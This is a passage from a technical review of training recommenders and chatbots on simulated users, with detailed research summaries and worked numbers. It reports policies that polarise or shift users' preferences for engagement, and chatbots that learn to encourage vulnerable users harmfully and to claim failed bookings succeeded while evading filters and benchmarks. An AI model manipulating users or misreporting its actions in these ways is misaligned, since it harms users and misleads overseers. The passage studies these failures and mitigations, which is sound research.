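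UserSim flagged 142 problems in 500 sampled lists, and human reviewers agreed with 95 per cent of them. Manual inspection had found only 36. The reviewers could confirm that a list was repetitive, but the shoppers did not say whether this bothered them, and someone comparing trousers may want to see five similar pairs.

The overall A/B test ran for a month, with 2.5 per cent of traffic on the new system and the control group on the manually set rules. Orders rose by 0.71 per cent, sales value by 0.46 per cent, clicks by 0.55 per cent and browsing depth by 0.34 per cent. Because the test measured the whole process, including the human reviewers and updates that took three to five days instead of two to three weeks, it can't show how much of the gain came from UserSim. A team of people updating the rules every few days might also have beaten rules that nobody had changed for a month.

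Simulator errors can do little harm in SR-Agent. If UserSim wrongly objects to similar trousers, the resulting rule change is small, and an A/B test can reject it before wider release. A policy trained on UserSim's judgements would not have this check between training steps. The deployment supports using language models to find problems for people to fix, which relies on the models much less than letting them supply the reward.

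### Which policies reach real users

Companies choose which of these results to publish. A team whose simulator-trained policy failed has little reason to write a paper about it, and may not want competitors to know. Suppose 40 teams each tested such a policy, and none of the policies had any real effect. At the usual threshold, about one team would see a statistically significant improvement by chance. If only that team published, readers would see one success and no failures. The published deployments show that good results are possible, but developers can't use them to estimate how likely a good result is.

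Live tests also tend to involve policies close to those already in use. Google's team changed how one policy weighed two goals, SR-Agent moves thresholds in small steps, and Taobao's researchers had to penalise unusual actions before their policy did well. This caution is sensible with real customers, but it also keeps each policy where a simulator is most likely to be accurate, so these experiments give little evidence about policies that differ greatly from those in use.

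Most of the measures count activity, which is only loosely related to value for real users. Someone who visits more pages on a food platform may be enjoying the choice or struggling to find something to order. A new YouTube Music user who looks at fewer artists may have found their favourites quickly or lost patience. Purchases are better evidence that people got something they wanted, but they don't show whether a buyer was pleased a week later.

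Some important effects may also take longer than a month to appear. Repetitive lists may tire users slowly, and a gain in clicks may fade once users get used to a new feed. If a recommender gradually changes what its users want, their clicks can keep rising throughout the test whether or not the change is good for them.

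## Simulations of recommenders that change their users

A policy can do harm even when its simulator predicts every reaction correctly. If recommendations can make people easier to please, a policy that maximises long-run engagement may learn to change them in this way. A more accurate simulator doesn't prevent this, and the policy may learn it more reliably as a result.

### Two ways to fill a feed with feuds

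Suppose a woman opens a video app 20 times and sees one screen of three clips each time. On a mixed feed she clicks on two clips per visit, or 40 in all. She has no interest in celebrity feuds.

In one version of the story, the simulator wrongly predicts that she would click on every feud clip. The policy fills her feed with them, and she clicks on none instead of the predicted 60. This is simulator exploitation, and correcting the simulator would solve the problem.

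In another version, the simulator predicts her behaviour correctly. She ignores the feuds for four visits, but by the fifth she is absorbed in them, and she clicks on all three clips on every visit from then on. The feud feed gets 48 clicks, both in the simulator and in reality. With a discount factor of 0.95 it still beats the mixed feed, by 27.4 discounted clicks to 25.7, though at 0.9 it would lose by 16.0 to 17.6. The recommendations have caused a *preference shift*, a change in what she wants. The new feed would look like a success in an A/B test that covered all 20 visits, but like a failure in one that stopped after four.

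Here the designers have estimated exactly how much the feed changes the user, and the policy uses that estimate. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's addiction example, the designers underestimated this effect.

### Polarising readers to earn more clicks

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call this behaviour *user tampering*. They use a causal diagram to trace the routes from a recommendation to a reward. A recommendation can earn a click directly, which is what designers want. It can also change the user's interests, which then affect later clicks. If recommendations influence what people want, a system that plans ahead could learn to use this second route.

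To decide whether a policy exploits user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans compare it with the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' interests. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the policy exploits user tampering. The definition is deliberately causal and also covers benign cases, such as a policy that shows beginners' pottery clips to build an interest in pottery.

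Their experiment uses a small artificial news feed. The recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user has a separate probability of clicking on each kind. A "strong left" user, for example, starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. When such a user sees a right-wing article, the probability of clicking on left-wing ones rises, up to a limit of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies of social media in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, and they stress that it is a great simplification.

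The recommender doesn't observe these probabilities, only how many articles from each source it has shown and how many of those the user clicked. It trained on five users, ranging from strong left to strong right. It used Q-learning, which estimates future rewards as DQN does. The researchers chose the simplest form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy.

With left-wing users, the learned policy went through three phases:

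- *Profiling.* For roughly the first quarter of the session it showed mainly centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed the user's leaning.
- *Polarising.* In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked.
- *Satisfying.* In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles to a user who was now more likely to click on them.

Right-wing users got the mirror image. Centrist users mostly got centrist articles, since the policy had no useful way to polarise them.

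In the middle phase, the policy gives up clicks to gain more later. For the strong left user, a right-wing article initially gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing one, so recommending eight of them loses 2.4 clicks. The policy recovers these if the user's click probability for left-wing articles is 0.16 higher over the last 15 recommendations, and the limit of 0.75 allows an increase more than twice as large.

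The same phases appeared with four new simulated users whose tastes were not in the training set, so the policy had not just memorised the five users it was trained on. However, the new users followed the same polarisation rule as the old ones.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a much simpler policy that picked sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck to the one with the best click rate so far. It earned similar total rewards without deliberately polarising anyone, although about three of its ten random articles would have come from the opposing side. Yet Q-learning settled on the tampering strategy each time the researchers retrained it. It was rewarded only for engagement, so even a very small gain was enough to favour that strategy.

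### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

A platform would want to know about such a strategy before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose to predict the shifts from logged data. They describe a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers uₜ and an item as another list x, so that the engagement is their product, uₜ·x. They assume that users choose from a list according to

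P(x) ∝ P(x in list) × exp(β uₜ·x)

where a larger β means less random choices. A neural network reads the lists a user has seen and the choices they made, and estimates their current preferences. The choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the logs.

To forecast the effect of a new policy, the researchers use it to recommend a list, sample the user's choice from the model, add the list and the choice to the history, and repeat. This produces a sequence of predicted preferences under a policy that no real user has encountered.

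The method uses two baselines to judge which shifts are acceptable. One is the user's *initial preferences*, under which any change is suspect. The other is *natural preference shifts*, the changes that would occur if the user saw random lists. Ideally this second baseline would describe a person who could see the whole catalogue and choose freely, but no platform has data on such people. For each baseline, the method estimates how engaging the chosen items would have been to a user with those preferences. The penalised training objective adds the two results to ordinary engagement, with equal weight.

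Carroll and colleagues tested the method on artificial users whose preferences were points on a circle. These users drifted towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. At some points on the circle they chose less randomly, which made them easier to keep engaged. The table shows results for policies that trained directly on these users, without a learned simulator.

| Engagement, judged by | Short-sighted policy | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
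|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning pushed users towards one region of the circle and got the most engagement. But the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value according to their initial preferences. Simulator error can't explain this, because the policy had trained on the true users. The short-sighted policy, which maximised only the next reaction, also shifted users, but less.

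The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines, as expected, since the policy trained on those scores. But engagement fell by 30 per cent, to below the level of the short-sighted policy. A company that depends on engagement might not accept that loss.

The researchers repeated the training inside the simulator learned from 7,500 logged sessions. For the unpenalised policy, the simulator predicted engagement of 6.49, and the true figure was 6.40. The policy still moved users away from their initial preferences, but a developer who checked only the reward would have judged the simulator excellent. The simulator was much less accurate at measuring the shift, estimating the policy's score under natural preferences at 1.48 when the true score was −1.83. It still ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one.

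Real preferences are harder to recover because the method needs a roughly correct rule for how people choose. It also penalises good changes along with bad ones. A viewer who discovers pottery through a recommendation has moved away from her initial preferences and perhaps from her natural ones. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat a large shift as a reason to investigate a policy, and do not claim that every large shift is harmful.

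### Chatbots that single out vulnerable users

The simulated users in these experiments follow equations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead used language models as the users and trained chatbots on their approval. In most settings, the simulated user was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. The chatbots learned to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid replies like those in the lowest-rated sixteenth.

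In one setting, users told the chatbot about problems such as gambling, drinking or anger. Some users were "gameable", meaning that their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the simulator rewarded replies that encouraged what they wanted to do. For the other users, it rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everybody else.

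The word "gullible" in a profile makes gameable users easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues tried subtler cues, now with half the users gameable. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to tell them apart by colour preference, and learned faster than before. When the opening messages were identical, so that the chatbot had to infer the user's type during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the rest.

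In another setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

The safeguards were disappointing:

- Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks, which made the problem harder to notice.
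- Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of booking instead, which the filter largely missed.
- Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after training. With 2 per cent of users gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from tampering, because their chatbots exploited users' existing weaknesses without needing to change anyone's values. Their finding about targeting also applies to recommenders. A policy that harms one viewer in 50 could have good average results, and an audit of typical feeds would probably miss the harm.

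Later work suggests that targeting depends on whether the system can tell users apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0 to 50 per cent, then tested the chatbot on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them written by people the community had judged to be at fault.

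The original model told about 34 per cent of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged, but it rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training population. The chatbot still distinguished at-fault posters from the others as well as before, but it sided with both more often. The increase was nearly as large for people who explicitly asked for honesty (11 points) as for people who made no request (13 points). When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the chatbot targeted validation-seekers, siding with them at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault.

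A recommender could plausibly show both patterns. It may be able to identify viewers who are easily drawn in from their long viewing histories, while new viewers would get a feed tuned to the average across vulnerable and other viewers.

### Narrowing feeds and compulsive use

A feed can also narrow without any incentive to change its users. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, ran four recommenders in a loop with LLM-simulated shoppers. In each of 15 cycles, every shopper chose one of five products, and the recommender then retrained on all the choices. The shoppers, about 4,900 for office products and 19,400 for toys, started with profiles written from real purchase histories. Every five cycles, the language model Qwen3-8B rewrote each profile to reflect the shopper's choices. All four recommenders were trained to predict the next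 item, without reinforcement learning.

For most combinations of recommender and dataset, each shopper's list covered fewer categories over time. Recommendations also concentrated on fewer products. For the sequence model SASRec, the Gini coefficient for toys rose from 0.60 to 0.91, where 0 means all products appear equally often and values near 1 mean a few account for nearly all recommendations. Recommenders that generate a product's code piece by piece generally narrowed their recommendations less. After 15 cycles on office products, the average overlap between two shoppers' lists was 0.22 with SASRec and 0.06 with OneRec, a generative model.

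Yang and colleagues caution that they did not calibrate the simulated shoppers against real behaviour on these datasets and ran each configuration only once. They say the results compare recommenders under the same simulated conditions and do not estimate how severe narrowing is in real life. The set-up may also exaggerate narrowing, since shoppers had to choose one of the five products even if none appealed to them. A narrower list also does not prove that tastes have changed, because a recommender can narrow its lists by retraining on its own results. Running the same loop with frozen profiles would help separate the two effects.

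Studies of live recommenders have found mixed results on whether they narrow individuals' choices. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reviews some in which recommenders led individuals to explore more while overall demand concentrated on fewer items, and others in which individuals' choices narrowed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) is named after the first pattern.

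Compulsive use involves habits more than tastes. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, model a user with two decision systems, one that plans towards goals and one that repeats whatever has been rewarding. The value the user gives to an action is

Q = β Q_planned + (1 − β) Q_habit

so a user with a low β acts mostly out of habit. Short visits to social media can turn into long ones, which have harmful after-effects. The baseline recommender earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it.

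Under this recommender, most users for whom the content was highly addictive ended up overusing the platform, and users for whom it was less addictive gradually left. Livella and colleagues then added a second module that was rewarded when users stayed away and penalized for long sessions. At first this reduced overuse but drove many people off the platform. When both modules learned from every interaction, more users alternated between social media and healthier activities. The researchers report that this substantially reduced addiction-like behaviour without sacrificing engagement, though their extended abstract gives no figures for either.

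### What a built-in weakness can prove

The researchers built the weaknesses into these simulated users. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule, Williams and colleagues told a language model to reward bad advice, and Livella and colleagues decided how easily a short visit becomes a long one. Their experiments are good evidence that ordinary training finds such weaknesses when they exist, sometimes even when very few users have them, but they can't show how common the weaknesses are in real people.

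A different assumption about how readers respond can reverse the result. If opposing articles made readers more moderate, the polarising phase in the news experiment would lose clicks both while it ran and afterwards, so the rewards would not lead Q-learning to adopt it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who consume less of the recommended content when they are influenced against their wishes, and whose opinions then drift back towards a personal baseline. A policy that tried to change these users' opinions would have to keep influencing them while they consumed less of what it recommended.

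Some evidence comes from studies of real people, mostly using chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with signs that an AI might be undermining the user's judgement or control. Users gave these a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Real approval can therefore reward harmful replies, as simulated approval did in Williams and colleagues' experiments, though these ratings do not show what a model trained on them would learn. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments that measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour on public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Similar experiments could estimate how susceptible viewers are to a feed, but they would have to run for much longer, and deliberately trying to shift people's preferences raises ethical problems.

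SUBER makes the opposite assumption, that users' tastes never change. A policy trained in it gains nothing by trying to alter those tastes, so it cannot learn to do it as a strategy. The policy could still change real viewers' tastes by accident, as the short-sighted policy did in Carroll and colleagues' experiment, but a test in SUBER would show no shift whatever the policy did.

Lusifer and the simulation by Yang and colleagues use a language model to update each user's profile, which makes shifts in the user's preferences visible. The size and direction of those shifts depend on the model's assumptions about how people change. If it predicts that viewers soon tire of feuds, the simulation will miss a viewer who becomes absorbed in them.

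### Earlier or later preferences

Even a perfect forecast of the woman's tastes would not settle whether the policy should serve her original tastes or her later ones. Twenty screens of feuds are worth nothing by her original tastes but 60 clicks by her later ones, and she may sincerely prefer her new feed.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make this choice explicit. They extend the Markov decision process so that the reward function has a parameter θ, which stands for the person's current state of mind and can change in response to the system's actions. Two natural objectives are then

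real-time reward: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

initial reward: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀)

Recommenders trained on clicks implicitly use real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In the paper's main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure has a reward of -100 because he hates it, but it turns him into a believer, so each later exposure has a reward of +100. Over three or more steps, converting him maximizes real-time reward.

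Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when training starts, the same objective rewards the system for continuing to show them to him, even if he would otherwise have come to reject them. Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly object that a system relying on an old model of a user would keep politics out of the feed of someone who had since become interested in it on their own.

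People who favour later preferences can point to education and acquired tastes, where the person who has changed often understands the choice better. But someone who has been successfully manipulated also approves of the result. Carroll and colleagues show that we can't settle this from the rewards alone, because the same rewards can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome. Bob's 100 points lost and then gained could equally describe a man who dreads his first swimming lesson and comes to love the water.

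Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, reverses the conflict. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will dislike the life once he has it. Respecting his earlier preferences therefore means helping to bring about a change he will regret.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find fault with all of them. Some encourage influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved the problem. The penalised recommender from 2022 was a compromise of this sort, giving equal weight to current, initial and natural preferences. Its designers described this as hedging their bets.

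## Experiments on limiting exploitation of the simulator

Developers can try to prevent exploitation by making the simulator more accurate, training the policy on many simulators, lowering rewards when the simulator's predictions are uncertain, or limiting how much the policy can change. These safeguards all target simulator errors. A policy that changes what its users want needs a different remedy, such as the penalty Carroll and colleagues tested.

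### Learning from real choices

In *Mirroring Users*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models to predict which item a person would pick from a list. The data covers eight domains, including films, books, games and news. Each example contains the person's profile and history, a list of items, and the item the person chose.

Logs rarely record why someone chose an item, so a strong model and a weak one each wrote ten possible decision processes for every example. The researchers looked for examples where the weak model was much less certain than the strong one, because it could learn the most from these. They dropped examples where none of the decision processes led to the real choice, treating them as noise such as accidental clicks. They then trained the weak model to prefer decision processes that led to the real choice over those that did not.

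The test lists had five items, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Model | Lists built by the researchers | News lists that readers really saw |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, before fine-tuning | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after fine-tuning | 55.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.2% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The fine-tuned model clearly beats much larger ones only on the constructed lists, where the researchers mixed the real choice with items picked at random or for their similarity to what the user liked. The model may have learned partly to recognise these added items, which would not help it predict reactions to a real feed.

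Dropping the unpredictable examples may also make simulated users less varied, and LLM user simulators already vary too little. Some of these examples will be accidental clicks, but others will come from real people with unusual tastes.

Wei and colleagues also added simulated choices to the training data of several recommenders, then tested the recommenders on held-out real choices. For SASRec on data from the games shop Steam, the share of real choices among the top five recommendations was 5.19 per cent without simulated data. It fell to 4.62 per cent with choices from the original Llama model and rose to 5.64 per cent with choices from the fine-tuned one. For NARM on MovieLens, the original model's choices helped almost as much as the fine-tuned model's.

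These recommenders were retrained on a batch of simulated choices, without reinforcement learning, so they had little opportunity to exploit the simulator. If the simulator were used for rewards, five dreadful films would earn one click, the same as five excellent ones, because it must choose exactly one item from every list. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model users who ignore a list or leave.

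### Imitating people well enough to fool a judge

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to write replies that a judge could not tell from the real user's, rather than to predict the user's exact reply. Exact prediction may be too strict a target, since the same person could reasonably have said many other things.

The judge, a large language model, reads the user's history and two replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1 (the real reply seems much more likely to be the user's) to 7 (the simulated one does). The simulator's reward is

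r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

so scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The researchers added this cap because the simulator had exploited the judge in early experiments. A reply that seems far more human than a real person's is probably exploiting the judge's idea of how people write.

The cap leaves some incentive for the simulator to seem slightly more human than the human, because a score of 4, which means the judge can't choose between the replies, earns only 0.5.

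Next, 360 people tried to pick out the real reply. On conversations with chatbots, they picked the simulated reply 57 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points. The figure was 49 per cent for a simulator trained only to imitate real replies, and 50 per cent for one rewarded for similar content. On Reddit discussions, the three figures were 50, 41 and 52 per cent.

The improvement on chatbot conversations therefore held for people as well as for the judge. But a perfect imitation would score 50 per cent, and a score of 57 may mean that the simulator exaggerates the traits people associate with a human author. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that a simulator could learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. They did not train an assistant or recommender on the finished simulator.

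A developer would also have to adapt the method to clicks. A judge can look for a person's style in a written reply but not in a single click, so it would have to assess whole sessions, as the second network in Virtual Taobao did with shopping records.

### Calibrating the simulator before training the policy

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains chatbot policies on a calibrated simulator. The chatbots tutor students in mathematics or help edit documents. The researchers first fine-tune the simulated user on recorded conversations, then freeze it while the chatbot trains.

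The reward comes from checking the final answer or comparing the finished document with a reference text. BLEU measures how closely the wording of the two texts matches, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Chatbot | Correct answers in mathematics | BLEU in document editing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Trained on fixed conversations | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Trained with an uncalibrated simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
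| Trained with a calibrated simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

Training with the uncalibrated simulator made the editing chatbot worse than no training. Wang, Yuan and colleagues report that such simulators accept wrong answers and reveal the correct one too early, so a chatbot can succeed without learning to do the task. Training with the calibrated simulator made the editing chatbot better than no training, but only slightly better than training on fixed conversations. In mathematics, the gain from calibration was within the variation between runs.

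However, the calibration data came from conversations in which a large language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user instead of a person. The same model played the user in the final tests and judged the mathematics answers, so calibration made the training user more like the test user. The experiment shows that making one simulated user more like another can improve a policy, but it does not measure how much either differs from real people.

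The paper also helps explain why calibration may not last. It proves a version of the simulation lemma that averages the simulator's errors over the situations one particular policy creates with real users. A simulator calibrated on the untrained chatbot's conversations may make small errors in those conversations but large ones in conversations with the trained chatbot. The researchers freeze the simulator, so it can't adjust as the policy changes. Keeping it calibrated would require new conversations between real people and later versions of the chatbot.

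### Training on many possible users

If no single simulator is right, a policy can train on several and learn to infer which one a real user resembles. *Sim2Rec* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach for the ride-hailing company DiDi. The policy recommends a daily task to each driver, with a bonus for completing it, and the policy's reward is based on completed orders minus the cost of the bonuses.

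The pranks example shows why recognising the user helps. At a discount factor of 0.95, pranks get 11.1 discounted clicks from an impatient user and 24.1 from a patient one, while a mixed feed gets 16.1 from either. If half the simulators are patient, pranks average 17.6, more than the mixed feed, so a policy that treats everyone alike will show pranks to everyone. A policy that could recognise each type from the start would average 20.1. In practice it must first learn the user's type from their reactions, so it would do somewhat worse.

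The researchers trained 15 neural-network simulators, using logs from different cities and different random starting points. Another network summarises how drivers in a city behave, and a further one uses this summary and a driver's own history to infer which kind of simulated driver that driver resembles. The policy bases its choice on that inference.

Several restrictions keep the policy from exploiting the simulators' errors. A penalty lowers the reward when the simulators disagree, and simulated sessions last at most five days. The policy may not offer a driver a task or bonus outside the range of the past 14 days. A filter also removes simulated drivers whose reactions make no economic sense, such as those who complete more orders when the bonus falls.

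They trained on 12 simulators and tested on one they had held out. The table shows changes from the policy that produced the logs.

| Version | Orders, training simulators | Orders, held-out simulator | Costs, held-out simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All restrictions | +1.6% | +2.0% | +0.9% |
| Without the disagreement penalty and related measures | +2.3% | +1.3% | −8.0% |
| Without the limits on offers and drivers' reactions | +8.2% | +8.1% | −10.0% |

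Testing on a held-out simulator revealed some of the exploitation. Without the disagreement penalty, the gain in orders shrank by 43 per cent when the policy moved to the held-out simulator. But without the limits on offers and reactions, the policy seemed to perform very well both in training and on the held-out simulator. It had learned to cut bonuses for drivers who all the simulators predicted would respond by working more. About 15 per cent of drivers fell into this implausible group in every simulator.

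A held-out simulator can therefore share an error with the training simulators when they all learn from similar data. Chen, He and colleagues found this error by changing the bonus and checking how the predicted response changed. Developers could test LLM user simulators in the same way, for example by rewriting a film's description without changing the film. However, common sense is a less reliable guide to people's tastes than to how they respond to pay, and it would not reveal that a simulator overestimates users' interest in pottery.

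In a seven-day live test, the complete system raised the average daily reward by 6.9 per cent. A policy that was trained on the same simulators but could not infer the type of driver raised it by 0.1 per cent. This is good evidence that adapting to the user helped, though the paper gives no confidence interval for the gain. The researchers tested the individual restrictions only in simulation. The simulators were not language models, and offering bonuses to drivers is quite different from recommending films to viewers.

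### Correcting rewards for unlikely reactions

Another method keeps one simulator but lowers the reward when its users do something that real users would be unlikely to do. Wu, Xie and colleagues, in *Sim-to-Real Interactive Recommendation via Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, add αΔr to the simulated reward, where

Δr = log P_real(s′ | s, a) − log P_sim(s′ | s, a)

Here s′ is the next state, and α sets the strength of the correction. Two classifiers estimate Δr. Both classify records as real or simulated, but only one uses s′ as an input. If using s′ makes a record look more simulated, the correction lowers the policy's reward.

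Suppose that after a screen of pranks a simulated user stays 95 per cent of the time and a real one 60 per cent. The correction is log(0.60/0.95) = −0.46 when the simulated user stays and log(0.40/0.05) = +2.08 when she leaves. Since she nearly always stays, the average correction is −0.33. The correction therefore lowers the policy's average reward for choosing pranks, where the simulator overestimates how often users stay, and leaves the reward unchanged where the simulator is right.

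The experiments used film and anime ratings, treating one genre or format as the simulation and another as reality. Training used all the ratings from the first and those of 200 users from the second. With adventure films as the simulation and crime films as reality, the reward correction alone raised the average reward from 0.291 to 0.310, matching the two sets of items alone raised it to 0.332, and training both together raised it to 0.341. Across six such tests, the reward correction alone gave gains of 2 to 16 per cent.

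These tests used logged ratings in place of real users. The method also needs real users' reactions to the kind of recommendation it is correcting. If no real user has seen a feed full of pranks, the classifiers' predictions about it are unreliable, and a policy in training is most likely to move toward feeds like this.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

Sim2Rec's disagreement penalty is an example of a more general rule,

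r̃ = r̂ − λp

where r̂ is the simulated reward, p measures uncertainty about it and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, an item scored 0.9 with uncertainty 0.5 falls to 0.4, while one scored 0.6 with uncertainty 0.1 falls to 0.5. The policy then prefers the second item. If λ is below 0.75, it still prefers the first.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, restate a guarantee for this rule. If λ times a policy's average penalty is always at least as large as the simulator's error about that policy, then the best policy under the penalised rewards has a real return of at least

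J(π) − 2λp̄(π)

for every other policy π, where J is its real return and p̄ its average penalty. If the truly best policy has an average penalty of 0.1 and λ is 1, training loses at most 0.2. The guarantee fails if the simulator is confidently wrong, because the penalty is then smaller than the error.

Penalizing uncertain predictions favors popular items even when the uncertainty estimates are right. Logs contain many reactions to popular items and few to obscure ones, so the penalty falls mostly on obscure items. The policy then recommends popular items more, and the next logs contain even less about obscure ones. Gao, Zhang and colleagues call this the *Matthew effect*, after the saying that the rich get richer.

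Repetition seems to put people off. Gao, Zhang and colleagues examined records of 27,285 users of a video app and 120,322 listeners on the music site Last.fm. Among people who were about equally active, those whose viewing or listening was more repetitive on a given day were generally less likely to return the next day. This is a correlation, and people who are losing interest may also make less effort to find something new.

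DORL keeps the uncertainty penalty but adds a term that favours situations in which the old system had shown a wide variety of items. This steers the policy towards exploring where the logs contain a broad range of reactions.

### Better estimates or stronger penalties

A developer can also reduce the need for a penalty by estimating rewards more accurately. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *ROLeR*, estimate a user's reaction to an item by averaging the logged reactions of the most similar users. If even these users are not very similar, the method lowers the reward:

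r = r̂ × (1 − d) + variety term

where d is the average distance to those users. If similar users watched a pottery clip with an average reward of 0.8 and d is 0.25, the reward before the variety term is 0.6.

KuaiRec, a dataset from the video app Kuaishou, records the reactions of 1,411 users to nearly all of 3,327 videos. It allows an unusually good test because researchers can look up a real reaction to almost any recommendation instead of predicting it. The reward is based on viewing time.

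| Method | Total reward per session | Session length (videos) | Reward per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator, no penalty | 12.0 | 15.6 | 0.77 |
| With an uncertainty penalty | 11.4 | 12.8 | 0.89 |
| DORL: uncertainty penalty and variety term | 20.5 | 26.7 | 0.77 |
| ROLeR | 33.2 | 27.0 | 1.23 |
| Trained on the true rewards | 36.7 | 23.6 | 1.56 |

The ordinary uncertainty penalty led to videos that people watched for longer but also to shorter sessions, so the total did not improve. Adding the variety term made sessions about twice as long. However, while the reactions to individual videos are real, the session lengths come from a rule the researchers chose. A session ends when the policy repeats a category too soon, or after 30 videos, so the test automatically favours variety.

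ROLeR's advantage over DORL comes mainly from more accurate reward estimates. An improved version of DORL had a total reward of 24.4. The new reward estimates alone raised this to 30.7, the new penalty alone lowered it slightly to 23.5, and the two together raised it to 33.2. The penalty's form also matters, since dividing the reward by the distance gave only 17.5.

These results suggest that developers with useful logs should improve their reward estimates before making the policy more cautious. But ROLeR relies on similar users having already reacted to an item, so it helps little with new items.

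### When language models agree

A developer might apply an uncertainty penalty to LLM user simulators by asking several models to rate each recommendation and lowering the reward when they disagree. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Models trained on mostly the same text could all overrate the same famous film, so the penalty would be close to zero.

Suppose five simulators each have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. Their ratings of an item would typically have a standard deviation of only 0.45, but the average of the five would typically be off by 0.92. With 100 such simulators, the average would still typically be off by 0.90, because averaging reduces only the errors that the simulators don't share.

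The size of this correlation for recommendations is unknown, but there is reason to expect a high one. In Zhou and colleagues' study, most of the general-purpose simulators made a customer-service agent look more successful than it was with people. Asking one model the same question several times is an even weaker check, because it measures how much the answers vary, not any bias they share.

A language model and a simulator fitted to logs learn from different evidence, so combining them should make their disagreement more informative. For example, the language model might overrate a famous film that the platform's users tend to abandon. But the log-based simulator has little data on new items, so its disagreement about them would be weak evidence that the language model is wrong.

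### Limiting actions or states

Developers can also restrict the policy without estimating the simulator's errors. The action constraint in Virtual Taobao and the KL penalty in GRPO limit the policy's actions, while Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty also depends on the states the policy leads to.

Suppose the old policy shows a screen of pranks 10 per cent of the time and the new one 20 per cent, choosing independently each time. The chi-squared divergence for each choice is only 0.11. But the chance that a user sees at least five screens of pranks in ten rises from 0.16 to 3.3 per cent, and the divergence in how often a session ends in this state is 0.59. A penalty on states therefore responds more strongly to the build-up of pranks than a penalty on individual choices.

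A penalty on actions can also block harmless changes. Replacing one pottery clip with another that is just as good changes the action but may leave the user in almost the same state. Penalising only the states would allow the change. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty also covers actions, so the recommender's freedom to make such changes depends on whether the developer treats the two clips as the same action.

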